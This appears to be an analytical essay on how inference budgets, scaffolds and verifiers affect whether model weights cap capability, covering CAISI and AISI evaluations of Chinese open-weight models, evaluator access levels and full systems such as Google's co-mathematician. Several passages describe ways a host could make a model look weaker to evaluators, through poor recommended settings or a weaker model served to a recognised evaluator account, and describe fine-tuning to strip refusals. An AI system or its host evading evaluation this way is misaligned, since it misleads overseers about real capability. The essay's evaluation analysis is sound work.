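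Later work showed that a model's ability to use inference depends on its training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100, for models trained to reason at length before answering science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI divided the gain using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could run with long reasoning on or off, and attributed about half to the new training and half to the extra reasoning tokens. This split depends on the assumption that the model was essentially its predecessor with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

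Reasoning training probably took less than 20% of the computation already spent on the models, yet it raised their scores as much as a tenfold increase in that computation would have. So even if weights set a ceiling, the amount of training computation is a poor guide to where it is. Two models trained with almost the same computation can differ greatly in how much they gain from a long inference run, but an evaluator who has the weights can test that difference directly.

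### How far Ord's argument reaches

The philosopher Toby Ord expects inference to undermine rules based on training computation. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) gives his example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that might use 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Ruiloba Portilla thinks his own findings slightly undermine this worry, but his exchange rate does not. Ord's figure lies between the 16,000 or so that rate implies, at 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each of the three orders of training replaced, and the roughly 3,000 implied by the corrected rate.

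Ruiloba Portilla and Ord disagree about how far inference can substitute for training. Ruiloba Portilla's GPQA figures cover about one order of magnitude of training, while Ord's example needs three. Ord accepts that current techniques often plateau at levels that more computation alone cannot raise, but he expects developers to find ways to push these plateaus back. He cites OpenAI's o3, which could use 10,000 times as much computation as the smaller o1-mini. The two models have different weights, so the comparison shows that developers can build models that use more inference, but not that any one set of weights can keep improving over the whole range.

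A host can also use inference to produce better weights. A developer runs a model with a large inference budget, trains a new model to reach the same answers without the extra work, and repeats the cycle. Ord calls this process iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in this way. Training on the results of search gave its final network a rating of 3,055 without search, roughly professional strength. Using search with the same network raised the rating to 5,185, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players.

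It is unclear whether the cycle would work as well for language models. The rules of Go settle who has won, but many useful tasks have no such check. Ord regards the lack of a public success with language models as a reason for doubt, and Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence circumstantial. But a commenter on the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that much of a reasoning model's value lies in producing training data for its successor. If the host trains and runs such a successor, it is using new weights, and a ceiling measured on the old ones no longer applies.

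### Sampling until an answer appears

A more basic argument is that no ceiling exists. The standard formula for a language model's next-token probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any text that fits within the output limit has some chance of appearing. If a verifier can recognise a correct answer, a host that keeps sampling will eventually find one.

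The argument is valid, apart from details such as rounding and software that discards very unlikely tokens. But the wait can be impossibly long. Suppose a task depends on 20 decisions, the model gets each one right a tenth of the time, and nothing reveals a mistake until the end. The chance of a complete success is

p = 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

so the host would need 10²⁰ runs on average. At $10 a run, the average cost in AISI's cyber tests, that comes to 10²¹ dollars, or roughly ten million years of the world's economic output. If each run cost a millionth of a cent, the bill would still be a trillion dollars.

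Training a better model would take far less computation. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that training GPT-3 took as much computation as generating 10¹² tokens with it. If an answer takes 1,000 tokens, the computation for one training run could instead produce a billion answers. That might be enough to find a solution with a one-in-a-billion chance, but for a chance of 10⁻²⁰ the host would need the computation of 100 billion training runs. The forum comment compares this approach to monkeys at typewriters, which might be an efficient way to get the words "Hello World" but not the whole of *Hamlet*.

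The sampling argument is also too broad, because even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, gives every text some probability. If "the model can do this" meant only that a correct answer would appear eventually, every model could do every task with a written solution, and the phrase would be useless to an evaluator. When an answer is found this way, the verifier does almost all the work of finding it.

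A better verifier can help much more than a larger budget. Suppose the host finds a way to check each of the 20 decisions before the model makes the next. The model then needs an average of ten tries per decision, or 200 in total, instead of 10²⁰ complete runs. The weights and the chance of getting each decision right are unchanged. An evaluator who had only the final check could correctly conclude that the task would take too many runs with that check, even though the host could complete it in an afternoon.

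Real tasks fall between these extremes. An attacker on a network often gets partial feedback, such as when a password works or a program crashes, but may not learn that an earlier choice has made the final goal impossible. The evaluator therefore needs to know both how often the model succeeds unaided and which intermediate results the host can check.

### What the plateaus measure

Ruiloba Portilla's curves mostly compare different models at different token counts, rather than following single models as their budgets grow. A flat curve could therefore mean that the models that used more tokens were no better, even if each of them would have improved with a larger budget. Other differences between the models could also affect the comparison by training computation, since models trained with more computation may be newer and have better data. For most closed models, the training computation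 is also an estimate.

The gpt-oss comparison avoids some of these problems because the models share a developer and a release date. But his calculation of their gains uses only the low and high reasoning settings, and two points cannot show whether a curve is flattening.

The data also come from ordinary benchmark runs at the settings developers offer, and even the highest setting may use far less compute than a state could buy. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his analysis leaves out repeated sampling with a filter, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest trade-off between training and inference compute. Scores on some tests may also flatten only because they are close to 100%.

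For an evaluator, the most important limitation is that the tests consist mainly of questions. The 1.6 million tokens in the GPQA example covered the whole test, while AISI allowed 50 million, about 30 times as many, for a single attempt at a cyber task. AISI's agents could try a command and see the result, and newer models' scores were still rising at the 50-million-token cap. We can therefore infer little from Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus about long tasks with feedback, and he notes that the available data lean towards science and mathematics.

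McFadyen and colleagues provide better evidence of plateaus than a comparison of different models does, because they followed each model as its budget grew. Some of their curves, such as those for medical questions, still went flat. But these results describe the weights in only one scaffold, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that the shape of the curve depends on the technique used to spend the inference. The effect can be large. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the last step up in reasoning effort added only about 3 points in the Standard harness. The same weights scored far higher in the other harness, so the small gain did not show that they were near a ceiling.

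### A ceiling for a stated budget and verifier

A useful claim about a ceiling has to specify the computation and the means of checking. Let B be the largest inference budget the host may use on a task, and V the verifier available to it. Then define

C(w, B, V) = the highest value of P(w, s, t, b) with b ≤ B,

where the host may choose any scaffold and other tools it can build, but can check its work only with V. The weights impose a ceiling below the agreed limit θ if C(w, B, V) is less than θ. Raising B can never lower C, because the host is free to leave part of the budget unused. A better verifier can also raise C, as it did in the task with 20 decisions.

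A report that a model failed a task should include the token budget. In AISI's tests, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, but some larger runs succeeded. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million could truthfully have reported that none of the models succeeded within that budget in that scaffold. Leaving out the budget would have wrongly suggested that the models' weights made success impossible.

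A budget is better stated in tokens or computation than in money, because prices fall. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, at roughly a third of the cost. Part of that saving came from new weights, so a host that kept an old model would not get all of it. Even so, a ceiling stated for $10 million would gradually cover more computation than the evaluator had in mind.

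## What does an evaluator gain from the weights that an API does not give?

An evaluator who holds the weights can choose how to sample from the model, how long to run it and what scaffold to use, and can train it further. An API gives less control, but it may include features the host built to make the model work well, and an evaluator with only the weights would have to reproduce them. Neither the weights nor the API provides the scaffold, tools and data that the host keeps for its own use.

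### Control over the run

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. An API may return only the resulting text, while anyone who runs the weights can read the probabilities. Suppose one step of a cyberattack needs a certain command of five tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. The chance that it writes the whole command is their product, or one in 100,000. An evaluator who samples ten answers will almost certainly see ten failures and learn little else, but one with the weights can supply the correct command and compute its probability in a single pass.

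*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also argues that these probabilities give more accurate estimates than sampling alone. But the method needs a known answer, and it gives only a minimum estimate if other commands would also work. It is harder to apply to a model that reasons before answering, because the answer's probability depends on the reasoning that precedes it.

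An evaluator that runs the model on its own servers can let a run continue for as long as the hardware is available, and the developer cannot replace the model halfway through the test. The evaluator can also see all of the model's reasoning and have the scaffold keep it for later calls.

Training can adapt the model to the evaluator's scaffold. The evaluator could run the model on a thousand software faults, keep the runs whose repairs passed the tests, and train the model to produce the same actions. That might recover part of the performance a model loses outside the scaffold it was trained in, as in the experiment that Liu and Han cite. The retrained model has different weights, w′, but its score is still a lower bound for the host, which could do the same training. Fine-tuning can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, so that the evaluator does not mistake a refusal for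 an inability.

An API can offer some of these options. Charnock and colleagues note that developers have in the past offered outsiders fine-tuning and token probabilities. But the API's host decides which options to offer and can withdraw them.

### Running the weights properly

The evaluator needs enough computing hardware to hold the model, and software that feeds it text in the expected format. Mistakes in either can lower the score. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US standards agency NIST, downloaded the Chinese developer's model and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed for the weights, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users.

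Lower precision can reduce a model's performance, so CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. This is a good check on the servers but a weak one on the scaffold, because the model answers each question in a single reply. A scaffold that deleted the model's reasoning after every action, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did, would still pass, since there are no later actions for the deletion to affect.

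CAISI also relied on Z.ai's recommended settings for sampling, context length, the system prompt and the retention of reasoning. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. Z.ai had an incentive to help outsiders get good results, but a host that wanted its model to look weak could recommend poor settings and publish similarly low scores. An evaluator who compared its results with those scores would then wrongly conclude that its configuration was correct.

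### What an API can add or hide

An API can produce a higher score than an outsider gets from the same weights. OpenAI offers two interfaces to its models. The newer one, the Responses API, retains the model's private reasoning across tool calls if the scaffold passes on the identifier of the previous response. OpenAI recommends it over the older Chat Completions API, and says its ARC-AGI-3 investigation was not the first to trace a surprisingly low public score to a harness that dropped reasoning. An evaluator could therefore use an official interface and still miss features that the model needs.

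If OpenAI handed over the weights instead, the evaluator could read and keep the model's reasoning. The evaluator would still have to build its own compaction, as well as substitutes for tools that run on the host's servers, such as a search engine or code interpreter. The model might work best with the kind of summary and the tools used in its training.

However, tools on the host's servers are harder to control. CAISI found agents solving hacking challenges by looking up the answers or walkthroughs online. It had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install necessary software, but they could also fetch newer versions of the code with the fault already fixed. An evaluator who runs the tools can block such shortcuts. If the host runs the tools, the evaluator may not see every page that a search returned.

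The evaluator may also not know whether a single model is answering. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in one try, and the host's server secretly makes five tries and returns one that passes a test. If the tries are independent, the API solves

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

of the problems. The evaluator would credit the weights with an ability that belongs partly to the server. This does no harm if the question is what the host can do, because the host really has a system that scores 83%. It does matter if an agreement limits the model itself, or if the evaluator compares this score with that of a model tested alone.

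A public API may also be weaker than the system the host uses internally. It may run a cheaper version of the model, filter some requests or limit the length of replies. Rate limits can also restrict the inference budget. At 100,000 tokens a minute, ten runs of a cyber exercise using 100 million tokens each would take about seven days. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had only one week for all their work.

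Testing a rival state's model through an API also shows the host every question in the test. The host could then train on the questions, or recognise the evaluator's account and answer with a weaker model. An evaluator that runs the weights on its own servers can keep the test secret.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define it. The taxonomy separates access to the model, information about it, and time, then combines these into three access levels (AL), each of which includes everything in the one before. The table includes only what is relevant to scaffolds, tools and budgets, and omits the information about training data, internal tests and safety measures.

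| Level | Access to the model | Information about deployment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; versions from different stages of training; a version without training to refuse; visible reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt; what the model may do and use | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; choice of sampling method; token probabilities | Settings for tools, data access and sampling | At least 20 business days |
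| AL3 | Full view of internal computations; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines | Design of the agent scaffold | More than 20 business days |

Downloading a model's weights gives the evaluator a different combination, with most of the model access in AL3 and unlimited time, but possibly less knowledge of the host's scaffold than an evaluator has at AL1. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. Their examples concern hidden faults in a model that only deep access reveals, but deep access has limits too, since an evaluator can't learn from the weights how the host's scaffold divides a task or when it retries.

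A developer discloses the design of its scaffold, including how it builds prompts and manages the loop of actions, only at AL3. An evaluator could build a similar scaffold from a good description, though running the host's own code would be more reliable. The disclosure also concerns the model as deployed, so a host could meet every AL3 requirement for its commercial product without mentioning a different scaffold that its military or research staff use.

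None of the levels specifies an inference budget. Twenty business days at a low rate limit could allow fewer tokens than two days without one. To test a host's full system, an evaluator would therefore need AL3, the internal scaffold, a connection to the private tools and data, and a token allowance close to what the host might use. No developer has given an evaluator anything close to this. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried even AL3's model access on a closed model.

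### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has not needed the developers' permission to test Chinese models, because the leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of them. Its first such evaluation, announced by NIST in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models from local copies of the weights, compared them with four US models on 19 benchmarks, and found the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking that November, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at that point, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

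The 2026 evaluations give more detail about the set-up. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in a plain ReAct loop from Inspect, an open-source testing program. It limited most agent tasks by *weighted tokens*:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Total input counts the record again each time the model rereads it. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, writing 500 tokens and receiving 2,500 tokens of results at each, and the scaffold never shortens the record. The agent writes 50,000 tokens and receives 250,000, but its total input is about 15 million. The run uses about 408,000 weighted tokens, nearly three quarters of them for rereading. CAISI's caps of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified and 1 million for its other main agent tests therefore allow longer runs than their size suggests. A host whose scaffold compacted the record could still fit many more steps within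 them.

In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests seems to explain much of the disagreement. V4 Pro was roughly level with leading US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but behind on several DeepSeek had not reported. One of these was PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, on which V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 60%.

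CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. Private tests also prevent a model from learning the answers in training, but the developer cannot use them to show what its own scaffold could achieve. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI has a political agenda. It points out that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap between the US and China, while CAISI's data show a widening one.

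CAISI also gave every model the same scaffold and token budgets, to make the comparison fair. But the same scaffold may suit one model better than another, and a minimal one held back a later DeepSeek model on Liu and Han's hardest coding tasks. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. The eight-month gap is therefore an estimate of how far the public weights lag in a plain set-up, and DeepSeek's own agents might narrow or widen it.

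By July, CAISI's overall estimate put GLM-5.2, released in June, level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. On ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. Refusals probably do not explain the difference, because CAISI found no refusals by GLM-5.2 in the ten ExploitBench tasks it checked.

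In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models from their weights and reached the US models through cloud APIs, with the developers' outer safeguards switched off for the capability tests. If Z.ai's own service has features that help GLM-5.2 and CAISI's servers lacked them, the measured gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models would be too large. CAISI did not query Z.ai's API, and it warns that results there might differ. A second set of runs through that API could have shown how much the service adds, at least on public tests that CAISI had no need to keep from Z.ai.

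### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

The UK's AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The table compares AISI's results with CAISI's. For GLM-5.2, the CAISI lags are the differences between release dates.

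| Model and tasks | Evaluator | Limits | Closest US models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | CAISI | 0.5 to 1 million weighted tokens on agent tasks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, four subjects | CAISI | As above; 300 messages on ExploitBench | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | CAISI | As above | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, short cyber tasks | AISI | 5 attempts at 2.5 million tokens | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
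| GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | AISI | 5 attempts at 2.5 million tokens | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, The Last Ones | AISI | 100 million tokens per run | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes agree closely about GLM-5.2's cyber skills, although they used different tasks and limits. The short tasks also give some evidence about how budget affects the gap. AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks instead of the usual 70. It allowed 50 million tokens per task, four times the 12.5 million allowed across the original five attempts. Each Chinese model still matched the same US models, and the estimated lag was unchanged. The models' abilities may have changed with the larger budget, but the Chinese models and their US counterparts remained comparable.

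The result on The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, is harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If the problem was planning, a better scaffold might help, and the host could build one. AISI could have tried several scaffolds or, because it was free to modify the weights, fine-tuned the model on records of successful attacks. It made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance. It says its results are probably slight underestimates, but it did not test how large the underestimate is by trying harder.

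Comparing models at equal token limits also leaves out differences in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a user could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. Many might fail at the same point, but the best of 70 would probably get further than the average run that AISI reports. Anyone hosting the model themselves would pay their own computing costs, which may differ from the advertised price.

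### Models the host has not released

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were public. CAISI says they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. AISI had planned to test the model once Moonshot released the weights, but the institutes published preliminary results before then. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence.

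Even with this limited access, testers found an important capability. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. If the rate is 10%, a host that made 30 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success. The exercise has no active defenders, so the result applies to weakly protected networks.

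Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe level of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading US models reached it on 20. The failures are less informative than the success, especially because results varied between tests of the same model. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 24.4% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's report earlier that month.

Moonshot could use Kimi K3 before outsiders could download it, and any developer may have a stronger model that it has not released. Two countries' internal models may therefore be ahead of their public ones by different amounts, so the lag between public release dates cannot show how far apart the internal models are. The published evaluations also test companies' models, which a government could fine-tune on secret data or connect to private tools. The US centre's new mandate is broader than such tests. NIST's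 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its new name, lists assessing the capabilities of "adversary SI systems" among the centre's tasks.

None of this is evidence that China has a hidden system ahead of the US ones. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet many Americans still suspect a secret advantage. She thinks much of that fear is psychological, and that people are mistaking ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities. She may be right, but tests of published weights cannot settle the question, because someone can accept every score and still believe that a secret system exists.

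## How far have full systems outrun the plain model?

Companies have published a few results that let us compare a full system with the model inside it. In the clearest case, a Google system for mathematicians solved about two and a half times as many problems as its underlying model did alone. But on some famous unsolved problems, a much larger budget produced only a few more solutions. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the scaffold, the tools or the budget.

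### Google's AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that organises many AI agents like a research group. A project coordinator agrees on the question and goals with the user, then opens one or more workstreams for each goal. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can start other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. The agents share files and message each other.

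The scaffold also enforces rules on the agents. A coding agent cannot mark its work finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts the code. Each workstream produces a written report, which every reviewer must approve. If the reviewers refuse, the scaffold marks the workstream unfinished and warns the user. The scaffold also keeps a record of failed attempts so agents in later workstreams can learn from them.

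Epoch AI tested the system on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and excluded the two public ones from the score. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the system's developers at Google could not see them or watch the work. The system had 48 hours for each problem and no human help. It solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of its agents, scored 19%, or about nine problems. Three of the 23 had not been solved by any system that Epoch AI had tested before.

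A gap of 29 points on 48 problems is too large to attribute to chance, but the scaffold may not account for all of it. Epoch AI usually tests models in its own harness, with a Python interpreter and a hard limit on tokens, whereas the co-mathematician had no token limit. In AISI's tests, a tenfold increase in budget raised scores on twelve FrontierMath problems by about 12 points with the scaffold unchanged. Some of the co-mathematician's agents could also call Gemini Deep Think, which may not have the same weights as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zheng and colleagues do not give the cost of either score. They report only that an attempt makes about as many model and tool calls as a long programming session with an AI assistant.

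Google also ran the system on 100 unpublished problems of its own, and some of the solutions show how the tools helped. The co-mathematician turned a question about geometric tilings into a logic puzzle, wrote code for it and solved it with a standard solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think, each called once, tried to solve it by theory alone, which was far harder. On another problem, the system looked up the exact wording of the theorems it needed, while the other two relied on more general theorems and could not match their conditions to the problem.

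The co-mathematician runs on commercially available models, and Google did no special training for it. An outside evaluator with access to the same models could therefore build a similar system if it had Google's design or good engineers of its own.

### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. It got one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

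Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different scaffold. Across all attempts, it solved five of the conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

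The successful attempts accounted for less than $5,000 of the more than $220,000 Epoch AI spent. The rest went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the cost of the official run as roughly $20,000, so spending eleven times as much appears to have raised the number of solutions from two to five.

The real return on the extra money was probably lower. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's harness used a cheaper model's prices. Attempts that reached the $300 limit actually cost between $545 and $572. At Astra's prices, the official run cost about $37,000. It also solved problem 1, which Epoch AI left out of the score because the solution had cost more than $300. Counting that solution, the first $37,000 produced three solutions, and about six times as much produced five.

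This comparison shows what a larger budget adds to one set of weights, but little about scaffolds. Epoch AI's scaffold let Astra delegate work to other agents, keep notes and search 476,000 mathematics papers. On an earlier set of open conjectures, neither this scaffold nor the papers improved on a basic ReAct loop. The requirement to write proofs in Lean also lowers scores. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

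By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. OpenAI thus went well beyond what Epoch AI had achieved with Astra, but TNW reports that the proofs came from a model OpenAI had not released. Better weights, a better scaffold or a larger budget could each explain the difference.

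Outsiders can sometimes quickly match a developer's internal results. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by an Anthropic mathematician that the public Claude Fable reproduced roughly half of these results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and nobody has made a like-for-like comparison. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable each reached one of the results in an ordinary chat interface. But these models had an advantage because OpenAI had already identified problems that an AI could solve. Someone starting from a long list of open problems would have to make many failed attempts to find them.

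### Gemini Deep Think

Google's Deep Think may be another full system built around a plain model, but the public descriptions do not establish whether the two have the same weights. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* says the system explores several hypotheses in parallel. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), which describes an earlier version based on Gemini 2.5, adds that the model can revise and combine its ideas and has more time to think. Google also developed reinforcement learning techniques that encourage the model to use these longer lines of reasoning. Such training changes the weights, so it may account for part of Deep Think's advantage.

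Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* describes the 2026 version as a reasoning mode built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz goes further in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, calling it a "runtime configuration" of that model, which suggests that the two differ only in how the model is run. Google's wording is consistent with this but does not rule out extra training.

Google DeepMind's table makes Deep Think's contribution look larger than it probably is. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the table compares Gemini 3.1 Deep Think at 84.6% with the older Gemini 3 Pro at 31.1%. The newsletter article *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives a fairer baseline, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think, which reduces the gap from 53.5 points to 7.5.

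An outside developer, Poetiq, also built a scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro and scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Hits 54% on ARC-AGI-2 Benchmark in Sharp December Surge*, an article on the minor news site Aigazine.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, with code execution | 45.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's scaffold | 54% | About $30 |
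| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 84.6% | – |

On these puzzles, a full system's lead over the plain model lasted one model generation. Poetiq's scaffold did better than the Deep Think version Google had built for the same generation of models, but the next plain model beat both, at about a thirtieth of Poetiq's cost per task.

Google's public product has also been weaker than a model it gave to only a few users. A Deep Think model that reasoned for hours reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google gave that model to a small group of mathematicians and academics, while the public got a faster version that reached only bronze in Google's own tests.

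### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its internal use of AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of them came from this platform, each agent averaged about 45 an hour.

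Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. The company produced these figures itself from internal messages and documents. They measure how much work the agents do, but not what 30,000 agents can achieve that one cannot.

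A large fleet of agents speeds up only some parts of a project. Suppose agents make a share a of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − a) + a/s].

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if agents did half the work instantly, the project would be only twice as fast, no matter how many agents worked on it. The work they have not sped up becomes the bottleneck. At Anthropic, that is already human code review, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

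The reported gain in staff productivity from Anthropic's Mythos model was about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recounts Anthropic's estimate that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the company's overall rate of progress.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts this calculation. It thinks a fivefold increase in the speed of people's work would be enough to double progress, and a fortyfold increase would much more than double it. In the formula above, a fortyfold speed-up doubles progress if it applies to 51% of the work, and a fivefold speed-up does if it applies to 63%. The disagreement may therefore reflect a fairly small difference in estimates of how much of the work AI can speed up. On either view, a fourfold gain would not double progress. But Anthropic's estimate concerns a particular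 model, and Claude's share of the work was rising quickly, so the estimate may not apply to later systems.

### What a million runs would buy

At AISI's average of $10 per cyber run, Noam Brown's $10 million would buy a million runs of up to 50 million tokens each, or up to 50 trillion tokens in total. If each run took 1,000 steps, that would be a billion steps, about the number of decisions that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed in August. Anthropic's agents may already take as many steps in a month as this hypothetical operation would in total, although they work on many different tasks.

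If the runs are independent and a verifier can recognise a success, the benefit of a million runs depends on the chance that a single run succeeds, and is not a millionfold increase in the system's ability.

| Chance of success in one run | At least one success in 1,000 runs | At least one success in 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |
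| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Increasing the number of runs from a thousand to a million helps a lot only on tasks where the chance of success in a single run is between roughly one in a thousand and one in several million. It adds almost nothing on easier tasks, which the system could already do, or on much harder ones, which it still almost always fails.

The Erdős problems show how hard it is to predict which tasks fall in this range. At $300 an attempt, $10 million would buy about 490 attempts at each of the 68 conjectures. If every attempt on the 56 conjectures involved had the same chance of success, the 172 failures are consistent with a chance of up to about 1.7%. Another 490 attempts at each would solve nearly all 56 if the chance were 1.7%, but probably none if it were one in 100,000.

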